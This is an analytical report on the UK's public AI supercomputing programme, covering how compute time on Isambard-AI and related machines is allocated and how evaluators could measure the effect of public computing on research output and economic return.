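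Bristol looks like a strong candidate. According to Olson, its team wants to build a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI and has secured ten times as much electrical power. That would be about 50 megawatts, well above what DSIT is asking for.

Even so, early 2028 looks optimistic for the first phase. That date is at most 16 months away, and the first phase could use twice as much power as Isambard-AI, which took 21 months from contract to full service on a site the University of Bristol had already chosen. A small part of the machine might open on time, as Isambard-AI's first 168 chips did.

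### What the new government has changed

The Labour government that replaced Keir Starmer's in 2026 has mostly kept his plans. Kanishka Narayan is still the AI minister, and the mixed-chip machine is going ahead, now under the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). On 6 December the government announced the first chip contracts, worth £146.8 million, which ministers had planned to award in the summer. BIST's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) names the winners as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, all British.

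Two days later the government announced an addition to the programme. Durham University will get £9.8 million for an "AIRR Foundry", a specialist supercomputer on which British chip companies can show their hardware to customers and investors. At that price it will add little to total capacity.

The bigger change is that ministers now justify the spending as part of an effort to "reindustrialise Britain". Their announcement of the chip contracts began with a promise of 450 jobs. If ministers judge the machine by British jobs and orders rather than by what researchers can run on it, they may be more willing to accept slower chips or later delivery.

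The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) also uses "delivered" loosely. Its total includes the new chip contracts, but researchers cannot use the chips until the machine that will run on them opens, in 2028 at the earliest. Bristol's experience does suggest, however, that signing a contract is a very important step.

### Why Bristol was quick and Edinburgh was not

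| | Isambard-AI | Edinburgh machine |
|---|---|---|
| Government first chose the site | September 2023 | October 2023 |
| Money that lasted | October 2023 | June 2025 |
| Purchasing began | September 2023 | July 2026 |
| Supplier chosen | October 2023 | Early 2027 (expected) |
| Full service | Summer 2025 | Early 2028 (expected) |
| Power for the computer | 5 MW | 24 MW |

The government chose the two sites within a month of each other, and Edinburgh already had a purpose-built computer room. The main difference was that Bristol had a signed contract with HPE. When Labour took office, that contract was nine months old and the first chips were in place, so cancelling would have wasted much of the money already committed. Edinburgh had no supplier to compensate and no half-built machine, so it was easy to cancel for a new government looking for savings.

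The second difference was the time spent on purchasing. Bristol chose a supplier in about a month, while the government was hurrying to have something to announce before the AI Safety Summit. For Edinburgh, the process started 13 months after the funding returned. Some of that extra time is reasonable, because the Edinburgh machine has to suit scientists in many fields and will cost more than three times as much. A month is also very little time to compare offers for a £225 million project, and Bristol may have paid more than it needed to. But it is hard to see why the government needed more than a year to invite bids for a project it had already planned once.

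Officials designed Isambard-AI to fit the power available at its site. Cambridge similarly added Zenith's servers to an established computing centre, and opened the machine only a few months late. For the mixed-chip machine, the government has instead set the budget and the types of chip before finding a site.

The government could reduce the risk by choosing a host soon and signing the contract for the established chips first, so that a late inference chip would not delay the rest. The second phase will still be at risk, because the parliament elected in 2024 has to end by July 2029, in the year when spending is due to pass £300 million, and the next government could cancel any part of the machine not yet under contract. If the phase goes ahead but is delayed by as much as Isambard-AI was, it could open as late as January 2031.

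## Who gets time on the machines

Until the next machine opens, researchers, companies and the government's AI bodies must share Isambard-AI and Zenith. Officials and reviewers decide who gets time on them.

### The ways in

In its Compute Roadmap, the UK Government divided the AIRR's capacity into tracks. A general track is for short projects from universities, companies and public bodies. Another track, for scientific missions such as fusion and medical research, awards time through calls with a deadline. Other tracks are reserved for AISI and Sovereign AI, which decide who uses them. The government did not say how large any track would be.

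A newcomer normally starts with the Gateway route, which gives 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. According to UKRI, an official checks that the project does something new with AI, has clear outputs and supports a government priority. Officials sort the applications into three tiers and award time once a fortnight, starting with the top tier. If there isn't enough time for everyone, they draw lots, giving priority to people who have never used the AIRR. A successful applicant should have access about a month after applying.

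Through the Rapid Access route, UKRI offers small companies 20,000 GPU-hours and aims to get them started within two weeks. An official only has to confirm that the project is in scope, would benefit from the machine and raises no compliance concerns.

Companies, unlike universities, must pay part of a project's costs themselves. In the largest open call, free compute could make up at most 70 per cent of a small firm's costs for industrial research, and 45 per cent for work closer to a product. If officials valued the time at £1.26 per GPU-hour, the minimum cost on Isambard-AI, a small firm using a million GPU-hours to develop a product would have to find about £1.5 million for staff and other expenses.

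### Letting the applicants judge each other

For bigger awards, the government has tried several selection methods in quick succession. In the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* of June 2025, academics had one week to answer 17 questions, and a panel of AI researchers chose among the applicants. The UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) gave applicants a month and used a panel of scientists, AI researchers and computing specialists. In UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, a call for medium-sized projects, applicants reviewed one another instead of being assessed by a panel.

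Officials then used that method for the largest call so far, described in the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). Each applicant scored up to five other proposals, and anyone who didn't submit their scores was disqualified. UKRI divided the applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect their own ranking. It then sorted the proposals into tiers, as it does for Gateway.

Suppose 2 million GPU-hours are available and applicants in the top tier request 1.5 million in total. All of them succeed. If middle-tier applicants request another 3 million, officials draw lots for the remaining 500,000.

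The method is quick. Applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August, a schedule that would be hard to meet if UKRI had to recruit outside experts for every proposal. But a fusion researcher may have to judge a medical project or read a rival laboratory's plans. The lottery seems sensible to me only if the reviewers can't tell which of the proposals in it are better. UKRI does require proposals to pass a quality threshold before they enter it.

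Reviewers looked for credible results in a priority area, ambition or novelty, and attention to ethics. They also wanted evidence that the applicant had used GPUs before and could not make progress without more of them. The priority areas were medical research, materials, fusion, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. AI safety was not on the list, though a safety project might have qualified under AI for scientific discovery, which covered new algorithms and software. Otherwise, a safety researcher who needs more computing time than a Gateway award provides has to get it from AISI's share.

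### What an award buys

GPU-hours are easier to picture as a number of chips running day and night for the length of the project.

| Route | Largest award, GPU-hours | Period | Chips running constantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | 9 |
| Medium-sized projects (2025 call) | 150,000 | 6 months | 34 |
| Turing AI Pioneer fellowship | 500,000 | 3 years | 19 |
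| AI for Science (2025 call) | 1,000,000 | 6 months | 228 |
| Open access (2026 call) | 1,400,000 | 12 months | 160 |
| Sovereign AI | 1,000,000 | Not stated | 114 if spread over a year |

Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellows are unusual in that they don't compete for computing time. UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* sets aside up to 6 million GPU-hours for the group. Each fellow starts with an equal share, and UKRI can reassign unused time.

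A Gateway award gives a researcher about as many chips as the typical academic in the American surveys already had, though better ones. It would cover half of one full training run from *Alignment Pretraining*. Researchers who adapt existing models can do much more with it. A Manchester team retrained an NVIDIA weather model to map British air pollution in two days on eight GPUs, according to the University of Bristol. That is 384 GPU-hours, so one Gateway award would cover 26 such runs.

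The largest open award is 3 per cent of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, roughly enough to train a small language model of commercial quality. Meta reported using 1.46 million H100-hours to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model it released in 2024. The 405-billion-parameter version took 30.8 million, nearly two-thirds of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, is about the size of the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, so training it would take slightly more than three of the largest awards.

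One company appears to have done much better than this. The University of Bristol describes Prima Mente's dementia model, Pleiades 2, as having 100 billion parameters and training on 80 trillion tokens. If the model used every parameter for each token, training would need about 34 million GPU-hours, and the company had one million. The figures are consistent if the model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, but the total number of parameters is then a poor guide to how much computing the award provided.

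### Big bets or small ones?

Two of the government's principles for allocating time are "Big bets over small wins" and "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone may apply, but ministers don't want to spread the capacity thinly. They complained that the old system prioritised keeping machines full over results.

A good argument for large awards is that some projects produce nothing useful below a certain size. The 1.4 million GPU-hours in one maximum award would be enough for 140 Gateway awards, but 140 researchers with five chips each can't train Llama between them, and a language model that runs out of time a tenth of the way through training is worth less than a tenth of a finished one. Small projects can also rent computing time elsewhere more easily. At October's neocloud price, 10,000 H100-hours would cost about £21,000, which a research grant could cover, while 1.4 million would cost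 nearly £3 million.

The case for many small awards is that nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and research on ordinary grants gives it considerable support. In *Big Science vs. Little Science* (2013), Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie compared the funding of Canadian scientists in three disciplines with their publications and citations. Scientists with more money had slightly more impact, but less per dollar. Kaare Aagaard, Alexander Kladakis and Mathias Nielsen reviewed two decades of such research in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* (2020) and found constant or diminishing returns to larger grants in many studies.

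These findings apply only partly to supercomputers. A grant mostly pays for people, and a laboratory with half the money can usually do about half the work. Citation counts also tend to undervalue a funder whose one enormous success makes up for many failures. But the studies still give reason to doubt that a bigger award to a stronger group will produce proportionately more, especially since the typical paper on foundation models at a leading conference used only four GPUs.

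Demand may also be spreading to more fields. Salmon reports that Technopolis found that references to AI grew fastest in the arts and humanities, by more than 200 per cent in five years, and concluded that future demand would probably come from many fields. This is weak evidence of demand for supercomputers, since a historian who writes about AI, or uses a chatbot to read old letters, may never need direct access to a GPU.

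Much of the disagreement goes away if a small award serves as a trial for a large one. UKRI already does this to some extent. In its 2025 call for medium-sized projects, it expected applicants to have used a smaller award first. Anyone who hadn't would spend the first month on trial, and UKRI would hold back the rest of the computing time until the project had proved workable. Its example of proof was having used at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This is a rather poor test, because it shows that the code runs on a large machine but not that the team has learned anything. A short account of early results would be a better reason to release another 100,000 hours.

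### Who applies and who wins

Good figures on who gets time are scarce. In an account of the official evaluation, Salmon credits 43 universities with 414 projects and calls universities the heaviest users, but gives no comparable total for companies. University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the machine's small first phase in early 2025, or about 1,700 each. A few projects have since been far larger. Besides the Welsh-language project, with its half a million GPU-hours, a group studying first-person video has used 180,000, and a project that built more than 600 financial forecasting models has used 50,000.

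The budgets of the calls give a rough idea of how much time is open to competition. UKRI set aside 8 million GPU-hours for the AI for Science call, and the open access call had the same amount. Adding 2 million for medium-sized projects, plus a year of the fellowships, brings the total to 20 million. That is about two-fifths of Isambard-AI's annual maximum, although some of the earlier awards were on Dawn. The open access call could support only five projects of the largest size, or 160 of the smallest.

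None of these calls has a published success rate. There is also no public breakdown of GPU-hours between universities, companies, AISI and Sovereign AI, and the scores of rejected proposals are not public. In the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*, the operators say that every call so far has been oversubscribed. This is compatible with the evaluators' finding of sufficient capacity, because a call can use up its fixed allocation while other parts of the machine stand idle.

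Canada's public programme discloses more. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) publishes how much processor time researchers request and receive each year. In 2024 they got 43 per cent of what they asked for. In 2025 capacity tripled, requests rose by only a tenth, and they got 84 per cent. The alliance still scaled awards by reviewers' scores and set a minimum score of 2.1 out of 5. These figures are for ordinary processors, and demand for GPUs is probably growing faster, but they suggest that demand for free computing doesn't always rise to match what the state buys. Equivalent figures for the AIRR could help British ministers decide how much of the twentyfold expansion to order.

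### Professors and start-ups

Competition for time has increased since Sovereign AI began supporting companies in 2026. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced six recipients in April, with up to a million GPU-hours available to each start-up. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cosine received 500,000.

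According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), companies submitted over 200 applications in three months, requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours in total. Isambard-AI would need 17 months to supply that if it did nothing else. The companies probably need less than they requested, but even a quarter of the total would be twice the GPU-hour budget of the open access call. Sovereign AI intends to support only a "small number" of companies and has closed the round.

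In April the government expected to give start-ups compute worth "tens of millions of pounds" during the year. At £1.26 per GPU-hour, £20 million would buy a third of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, or a fifth at October's neocloud price. In June ministers promised to double the start-ups' compute. Salmon quotes the evaluators' warning that, as Sovereign AI and other routes expand, "demand indicators are starting to already appear constrained by system capacity". Once capacity is the limit, any extra hours for a company reduce the time available to other users.

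Several of the start-ups offer the state something in return by giving Sovereign AI a right of first refusal on later investment. This lets it choose to invest before others do, but the state would still have to pay for its shares, which limits the right's value. Academics can reply that their results are free for everyone to use, and that they have fewer alternatives. A promising company can raise money and rent chips, while most of the academics in the American survey had no cloud budget. Technopolis found that British industry already relies heavily on commercial clouds.

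Ministers have begun to act on this difference. The UK government's *Cloud access call* offered small companies up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project in July 2026, enough for about 190,000 H100-hours at the neocloud price. Companies whose work runs on a few chips at a time could move to the cloud without losing much, leaving Bristol's tightly connected chips to people who need hundreds at once. But some of the start-ups are training large models and need those connections as much as any university does. The Bristol team is also preparing a service to run finished models for a wide range of users, which will share the same 5,448 chips.

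## Whether public computing power changes research output

People who use public supercomputers publish a lot, but they might have published nearly as much without them. Reviewers tend to give machine time to strong research groups, which publish a lot whatever computers they have. *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025), an evaluation for UKRI of the Edinburgh simulation machine, quotes a user who called it and its predecessor "vital to most of my 300+ publications". A scientist that productive would surely have found another computer for some of the work.

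To measure what a public machine achieves, an evaluator has to estimate what its users would have produced without it. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so evaluators usually compare the users with similar researchers who didn't get time on the machine. Most of the difficulty is in finding researchers who are similar enough.

### One set of numbers, four answers

In this invented example, 100 research groups apply for time on a public machine and 50 get it. The figures are average papers per group.

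| | Year before the award | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Losers | 4 | 5 | +1 |

An evaluator who looks only at the year after the award finds that winners publish twice as much as losers, and might credit the machine with five papers per group. But the winners were already ahead. Comparing them with their own past gives an effect of two papers. The losers also improved, perhaps because the whole field was growing, so a more careful evaluator subtracts their gain:

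(10 − 8) − (5 − 4) = 1 paper

This method, called difference in differences, assumes that without the machine the winners would have gained as many papers as the losers did. If the output of every group in the field was instead growing by 25 per cent a year, the winners would have gone from 8 papers to 10 anyway, and the machine had no effect. The evaluator can't tell from these numbers which assumption is right. A longer record of earlier years would help, but good reviewers pick groups that are about to do well, and past output doesn't fully predict which groups those are.

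Unsuccessful applicants may also have used another computer. One ARCHER2 user told Herr's team that without the machine they would have had to work with a supercomputing centre abroad and compromise on their projects. Researchers can usually get some other computer, so the right comparison for a government deciding whether to buy a machine is with the next best one the researchers could get.

### Lotteries, cut-offs and opening dates

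Officials draw lots when acceptable proposals to the AIRR's entry-level Gateway route need more computing time than is available, which already gives UKRI the basis for a good experiment. Winners and losers should be equally able on average, so a large later difference in their output is probably due to the award. An evaluator would only have to keep both lists of names and count what each group produced over the next few years. Because UKRI favours people who have never used the AIRR, the evaluator would have to compare newcomers with other newcomers.

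Losers can apply again a fortnight later, which blurs the comparison. Suppose, again as an invented example, that 95 per cent of winners and 45 per cent of losers end up using a public machine, and that winners average 2.4 papers and losers 2.0. Dividing the difference in papers by the difference in use gives the effect of using the machine, for the people whose access depended on the draw:

(2.4 − 2.0) ÷ (0.95 − 0.45) = 0.8 papers

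The experiment would need a lot of applicants, since some projects produce no papers and others produce ten. By a common rule of thumb, each group needs about 16 × (s ÷ d)² members, where s is the standard deviation (the typical spread between projects) and d is the effect the evaluator hopes to detect. With a spread of three papers and an effect of one, the experiment needs 144 winners and 144 losers. At 10,000 GPU-hours each, the winners would use 1.44 million GPU-hours, about as much as the largest single award in the 2026 open call, and UKRI would have given out that time anyway. But an award of that size may well add less than one paper per project, and detecting an effect of half a paper would take 576 projects in each group.

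A lottery also can't provide evidence about the best proposals, because they all get time and leave no losers to compare them with.

When officials rank proposals by score, an evaluator can compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren did this for American medical research in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They found that winning a standard federal grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to roughly one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. They suggested that many applicants who narrowly missed out had found money elsewhere.

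Computing time may be harder to replace than a grant, since few organisations can lend a thousand connected chips. Still, a simple comparison of funded and unfunded scientists would have suggested a much larger effect than a comparison of applicants just above and just below the funding line. To use the second method for the AIRR, UKRI would have to keep rejected applicants' scores and track their later work. The method would work less well for the start-ups, because Sovereign AI supports so few applicants that hardly any would fall just above the line.

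Evaluators can also use the dates on which machines open. If researchers in some fields get a suitable machine two years before researchers in others, the later group provides a comparison for the earlier one. The coming gap between ARCHER2's closure and the opening of its successor will allow a similar comparison, but with researchers who lose access. Materials scientists used 42 per cent of ARCHER2's time, so an evaluator could see whether groups that relied on it heavily fall behind similar groups that used other machines. Papers appear long after the computing is done, so any drop in output might not show until 2028 or later. Heavy users have also known about the gap in advance and may have run their biggest simulations early.

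### The first evaluation of the AIRR

The government commissioned an evaluation of the AIRR before Isambard-AI had fully opened. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, London Economics won the contract in February 2025 for £265,224, about 0.1% of the £250 million programme. The contract required the firm to assess whether the programme had increased scientific output, built a skilled workforce, spread the use of AI and made AI safer, and what had gone well or badly in setting it up.

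BIST published the result in November 2026 as a "baseline" evaluation. The term fits because London Economics' contract ran to the end of March 2026, when Bristol's full machine had been open to users for about eight months. That is long enough to learn who had applied and whether the computers worked, but too short for most research to produce papers, let alone for other scientists to cite them or companies to build on them.

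The 43 universities that took part ran 414 projects. According to Salmon, the vast majority of users surveyed said the benefits outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. Around two-fifths said access had led to new products, services or other innovations. The evaluators also found that the people who built and ran the machines had gained skills, and that the programme had made it easier for universities and companies to work together.

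The two-fifths figure is the closest thing to a measure of output in these results, but it is weak evidence. An "innovation" could be a drug candidate or a faster piece of code. Respondents had received valuable computing time free of charge and might want more. They also had to judge what they would have achieved without it, which is the hardest part of the problem. Researchers who never got time presumably have innovations too, and the figure doesn't measure how many.

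Salmon gives no response rate, and a low one would make the results very uncertain. Suppose a programme has 1,000 users, 250 answer a survey and 100 of those report an innovation. The reported share would be 40 per cent, but the true share among all users could be anywhere from 10 to 85 per cent, depending on the other 750. On ARCHER2, about 200 people answered Herr's survey, equal to about 3.5 per cent of the roughly 5,750 accounts that had run jobs since 2021, although many of those accounts must have belonged to people who had moved on.

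ARCHER2's users were also more enthusiastic. Of those who answered, 81 per cent agreed that the machine had enabled new innovations, twice the share in the AIRR survey. The gap may only reflect how early the AIRR survey came, since some ARCHER2 users had been working on the machine for more than four years. The questions may also have differed, so the gap is no reason to think the AIRR is doing badly.

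A baseline can record the starting point so that a later evaluation can measure change. UK government guidance on evaluating AI projects, written mainly for departments that use AI in their own work, advises officials to think early about what baseline data they will need. For the AIRR, the most useful data would cover people who applied and were rejected, or who never applied. If the data covered only users, a second evaluation in 2028 could show that they were publishing more than in 2025, but it couldn't show whether the AIRR was the reason, because nearly everyone else in AI will be publishing more too.

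DSIT considered better methods when it sought an evaluator. Its order form, *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2025), lists experimental and quasi-experimental evaluation among the relevant types of work, alongside interviews and focus groups. Quasi-experimental methods include the cut-off and opening-date comparisons described above. The form doesn't show which methods the evaluator, London Economics, used.

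### What is in the £6?

BIST's companion study, the *UK AI compute benefits realisation report*, gives a central estimate that AI compute returns £6 for every £1 of public spending. The estimate covers Britain's investments in AI compute more broadly, so it does not measure the AIRR's own return. Most of it must be a forecast, because Isambard-AI had been fully open for only 15 months when the study appeared, and research usually takes many years to affect the economy.

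Herr's ARCHER2 study put the return at £8.3 per £1. The study is a useful guide to how economists make such estimates and how much a minister can learn from them. These are the main parts of the estimate, in 2025 prices.

| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Spillovers from academic research | 3,720 |
| Products, spin-out companies, trained staff, avoided cloud costs and similar benefits | 517 |
| Remaining value of publications and citations | 29 |
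| **Total benefits** | **4,266** |
| Buying and running the machine | 100 |
| Research grants | 412 |
| **Total costs** | **512** |

Spillovers are gains to companies and the public from research they did not pay for. They make up 87 per cent of the benefits in the ARCHER2 study. Economists cannot observe spillovers directly, so they commonly estimate them by multiplying research spending by a figure from earlier studies. An impact study for King's College London used this method and estimated £6.3 of extra output for every £1 the university invested in research. In the ARCHER2 study, spillovers work out at £9 for every £1 of grants. Using the King's figure instead would lower ARCHER2's return from £8.3 to £6.1, even though the research would be the same. The choice of spillover figure alone can therefore produce a difference about as large as the one between ARCHER2's £8.3 and the £6 for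 AI compute.

Only a fifth of the £512 million cost was for the supercomputer, and the rest was for grants. University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* mentions the £400 million of research funding in its text, but its headline attributes the whole return to the supercomputer. The study is better evidence that public research pays off than that supercomputers do, although EPCC's director called it a "resounding justification" of government investment in supercomputers.

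DSIT's *The value of public R&D* (2025) estimates that £1 of civil research spending generates £8 of net economic benefits on average, without counting most gains to health, security or the environment. Herr's central estimate of ARCHER2's return is almost the same, so it gives little reason to think that research with a supercomputer is a better use of public money than other research. Taken at face value, the £6 estimate for AI compute would make it a slightly worse use, although the two estimates may count different things.

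A minister choosing how to spend the money needs to know what the machine adds. Suppose that without ARCHER2 the research councils had spent the same £412 million of grants on work that needs no supercomputer. The machine's contribution is then the £4,266 million of benefits minus whatever that other research would have returned. On Herr's totals, the result depends heavily on one assumption:

| Return on £1 of other research | Benefits without ARCHER2 | Added by the machine | Added per £1 spent on the machine |
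|---|---|---|---|
| £8 | £3,295m | £971m | £9.7 |
| £9 | £3,707m | £559m | £5.6 |
| £10 | £4,119m | £147m | £1.5 |

Buying ARCHER2 was an excellent decision if other research returns £8, but the machine barely paid for itself if other research returns £10. Economists can't measure the return on research nearly accurately enough to choose between these rows. Herr's 90 per cent range for ARCHER2 runs from £4.6 to £24.1.

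In one of its two attempts at a proper counterfactual, the study estimated what would have happened if the councils had kept the previous machine, ARCHER, running. ARCHER would have produced benefits of £1.46 billion at a cost of £217 million, so the new machine added £2.8 billion in benefits for an extra £294 million, or £9.5 per £1. This takes some account of other computers. But £251 million of the extra cost is grants, and the scenario assumes the councils would not have spent that money if they had kept ARCHER. They would more likely have given it to other scientists.

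Herr also calculated a return of £5.2 per £1 without the spillovers, by dividing the £517 million of other benefits by the cost of the machine alone. For research that could have run on a commercial cloud, the calculation counts only the saving on the bill as a benefit. This approach is more convincing because it takes account of what users would otherwise have had to do. But grants helped to pay for the trained staff and new products that make up some of the £517 million. Dividing by the full cost of £512 million gives a return of about £1 per £1.

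The same adjustment could matter for the £6, since many users of AI computing have alternatives. Salmon reports that almost half of users in Technopolis's survey had access to local or private clusters, and that national facilities provided just under a third of the computing academics used. If half the benefits behind the £6 would have arisen on other machines, the return would be £3, plus whatever the other machines' owners saved. The return would stay above £1 as long as more than a sixth of the benefits would not have arisen without the public machines. That is a fairly comfortable margin for spending something on AI computing, but it doesn't help in choosing between more chips and more doctoral students, who also generate spillovers.

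### More papers?

*Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output* (2015), by Amy Apon, Linh Ngo, Michael Payne and Paul Wilson, is the best-known attempt to measure the effect of supercomputers on research output. It compared American universities with and without powerful computers on campus, and estimated how efficiently departments in eight subjects turned their resources into research. Local supercomputers were associated with greater efficiency in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and evolutionary biology, but not in computer science, economics or English. The results for history were mixed.

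The comparison included English and history as a check. Historians at that time had little use for a supercomputer, so if their departments had also done better at universities that owned one, the likely explanation would be that rich universities do better in most subjects. English departments did no better at those universities, but history departments showed some sign of an advantage. The pattern across the sciences is what one would expect if the machines helped, but universities that bought a supercomputer may also have invested more in physics and chemistry.

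The finding for computer science, which sounds discouraging for the AIRR, is out of date. The data come from before neural networks took over the field, when most computer scientists could work on a desktop. An earlier paper by Apon and others (2010) may be more relevant. It found that American universities published more and won more federal money when they had a machine on the TOP500 list, and that the advantage faded quickly as the machine aged. If that holds for AI, one big purchase will raise output less than regular smaller ones.

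American evaluators later took a different approach with XSEDE, a programme that, until 2022, helped scientists use a network of federally funded supercomputers. Craig Stewart and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked for the programme, added up what its services would have cost on the open market. They put the value at $1.87 per $1 spent on a conservative estimate and $3.24 on their best one. These figures are much lower than £6 or £8.3 because they leave out the benefits of the research. They show that the programme supplied its services more cheaply than the market would have, but not that scientists discovered more as a result.

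For ARCHER2, Herr's team counted 2,142 papers from 2022 onwards. The count includes every paper reported under a research grant that mentioned ARCHER2, even if the machine had nothing to do with that paper. But it leaves out papers that weren't reported to UKRI and those yet to be published.

Nobody has published an estimate of this kind for AI researchers in Britain. American survey evidence suggests that many of them would not have published more with extra chips. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked AI researchers in the United States what held back their projects. The more than 500 who replied worried more about finding talented people and good data than about compute, and academics differed little from researchers in industry. But those who already used a lot of compute wanted more, which fits the AIRR's mix of a few very large projects and many small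 ones. The survey is more than two years old, and newer AI research often involves running large models many times, so compute may be a more common problem now.

### Better papers?

ARCHER2 papers receive 2.6 times as many citations as the average paper of the same age and field. The figure is 4.2 in environmental science and 3.2 in computer science. These comparisons are with papers worldwide, whereas most ARCHER2 papers came from people who had won competitive grants, often at Imperial, Oxford or University College London. Such people write better-cited papers than average with or without a supercomputer, so the figures don't isolate the machine's effect on quality. A fairer comparison would be with papers by other holders of grants from the same councils.

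A few highly cited papers also raise the average. Only 22 of the 2,142 had more than 100 citations. If a national machine is meant to make a few exceptional results possible, the average is the wrong measure, and it would be more useful to examine whether those 22 papers could have been written without ARCHER2.

In Herr's survey, 82 per cent of users strongly agreed that the machine had raised the quality of their research, and 84 per cent that it had let them do more of it. Answers to more specific questions were more cautious. Among the 61 respondents who had developed software on the machine, 28 per cent said this would have been impossible without it, while 30 per cent said it had made only a small or medium contribution. These answers are probably more reliable, because respondents could choose among several levels of contribution instead of agreeing with a flattering statement.

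Hao and colleagues found an association between citations and processing power for AI papers, but it has the same weakness. Well-known groups have more chips and also get more citations.

### Which questions researchers can ask

Public machines probably have their clearest effect on the choice of research questions. Here an evaluator can often work out the counterfactual with arithmetic. A team at Imperial College London used ARCHER2 to simulate patients' hearts, so that doctors could test treatments on a model first. One of its studies needed 500 simulations, each on 512 processor cores for five hours:

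500 × 512 × 5 = 1.28 million core-hours

A departmental server with 128 cores would take 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, to do this work if nobody else used it. The whole of ARCHER2 could do it in under two hours. The team might have run a smaller study, but it could not have run this one on an ordinary university machine. The same reasoning applies to safety experiments such as *Alignment Pretraining*.

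Paper counts don't show how a lack of computing power changes the questions scientists study. A scientist without a supercomputer can still publish on questions small enough for her own server, and her output may not fall at all. The larger questions go unanswered, which is a serious loss only if they were worth more than the ones she studied instead.

These calculations don't rule out that researchers could have used other machines. The lack of a British machine did not stop the chemistry team from Imperial and DeepMind, which ran its neural networks in Germany. In Herr's survey, 80 per cent strongly agreed that ARCHER2 had enabled work they could not have done otherwise, but some of them, like the user who would have gone abroad, must have meant work that would have been harder without it, not impossible.

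Free computing can also steer research toward what its owners want. A physicist whose best idea lay outside the priority areas of UKRI's 2026 open call had a reason to work on something else. That shift would be an effect of the AIRR on research, but it would come from the rules for awarding computing time, which ministers could change without buying more chips.

### Who can take part

Small allocations can reach many people. EPCC gave out 3 per cent of ARCHER2's time at its own discretion, which served 42 per cent of active accounts. Most of the academics in this group were students or early-career researchers. Researchers funded by the engineering research council made up 44 per cent of active accounts and used 80 per cent of the time.

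If ministers want more people to learn to use large machines, they can therefore train them with a small part of the present capacity. More than 2,650 students and postdoctoral researchers had used ARCHER2 by 2025, and Herr estimated that over 800 had gone or would go into British industry. Many would have had technical careers anyway, so the machine's effect on the number of people in such careers is unknown, though using it may have made them better at their jobs.

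An older technology provides stronger evidence. In *Restructuring Research* (2008), Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb studied BITNET, an early computer network that American universities joined at different times in the 1980s. They compared universities that had connected with those that had not yet. Middle-ranking universities gained most, largely by working more with the top ones. Unlike a supercomputer, a network can be shared without leaving less for other users. But the study shows that access to computing can help people outside the leading institutions, and that researchers can use the dates when access opens to detect the effect.

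The AIRR's 43 universities are fewer than a third of the British total. Whether the programme has widened access depends on how many of them had no comparable machine before, which the total doesn't show. American officials have been more explicit about this aim, telling Congress that they would judge their own pilot partly by how many underserved researchers it reached, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Reach is easier to measure than scientific output, but a programme could reach many of these researchers without changing what anyone discovers.

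### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of evidence differ in how well they deal with the counterfactual. This ranking puts the strongest first.

| Evidence | Main effect it bears on | How it handles the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations of what fits on a smaller machine | Which questions researchers study | Well for a single project, unless another large machine was available |
| BITNET's opening dates | Who takes part | Fairly well, but for a network in the 1980s |
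| American universities with and without supercomputers | Number of papers | Partly, with English and history as a check |
| Citations of ARCHER2 papers | Quality | Poorly, since the comparison is with average papers worldwide |
| Surveys of ARCHER2 and AIRR users | All four | Poorly, since users have to guess |
| Returns of £6 and £8.3 per £1 | Economic value | Through assumptions, which largely determine the answer |

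Jacob and Lefgren's study of medical grants is better designed than anything in the table, but it concerns funding rather than computing power. UKRI could produce a comparable study of the AIRR within a few years, because it already scores proposals and draws lots. It would need to keep the names and scores of unsuccessful applicants and count their papers as well as the winners'. The first evaluation cost the equivalent of 210,000 GPU-hours at the minimum cost of £1.26 each, or less than two days of Isambard-AI. A second evaluation that followed unsuccessful applicants might cost several times as much, but still far less than a £750 million machine.
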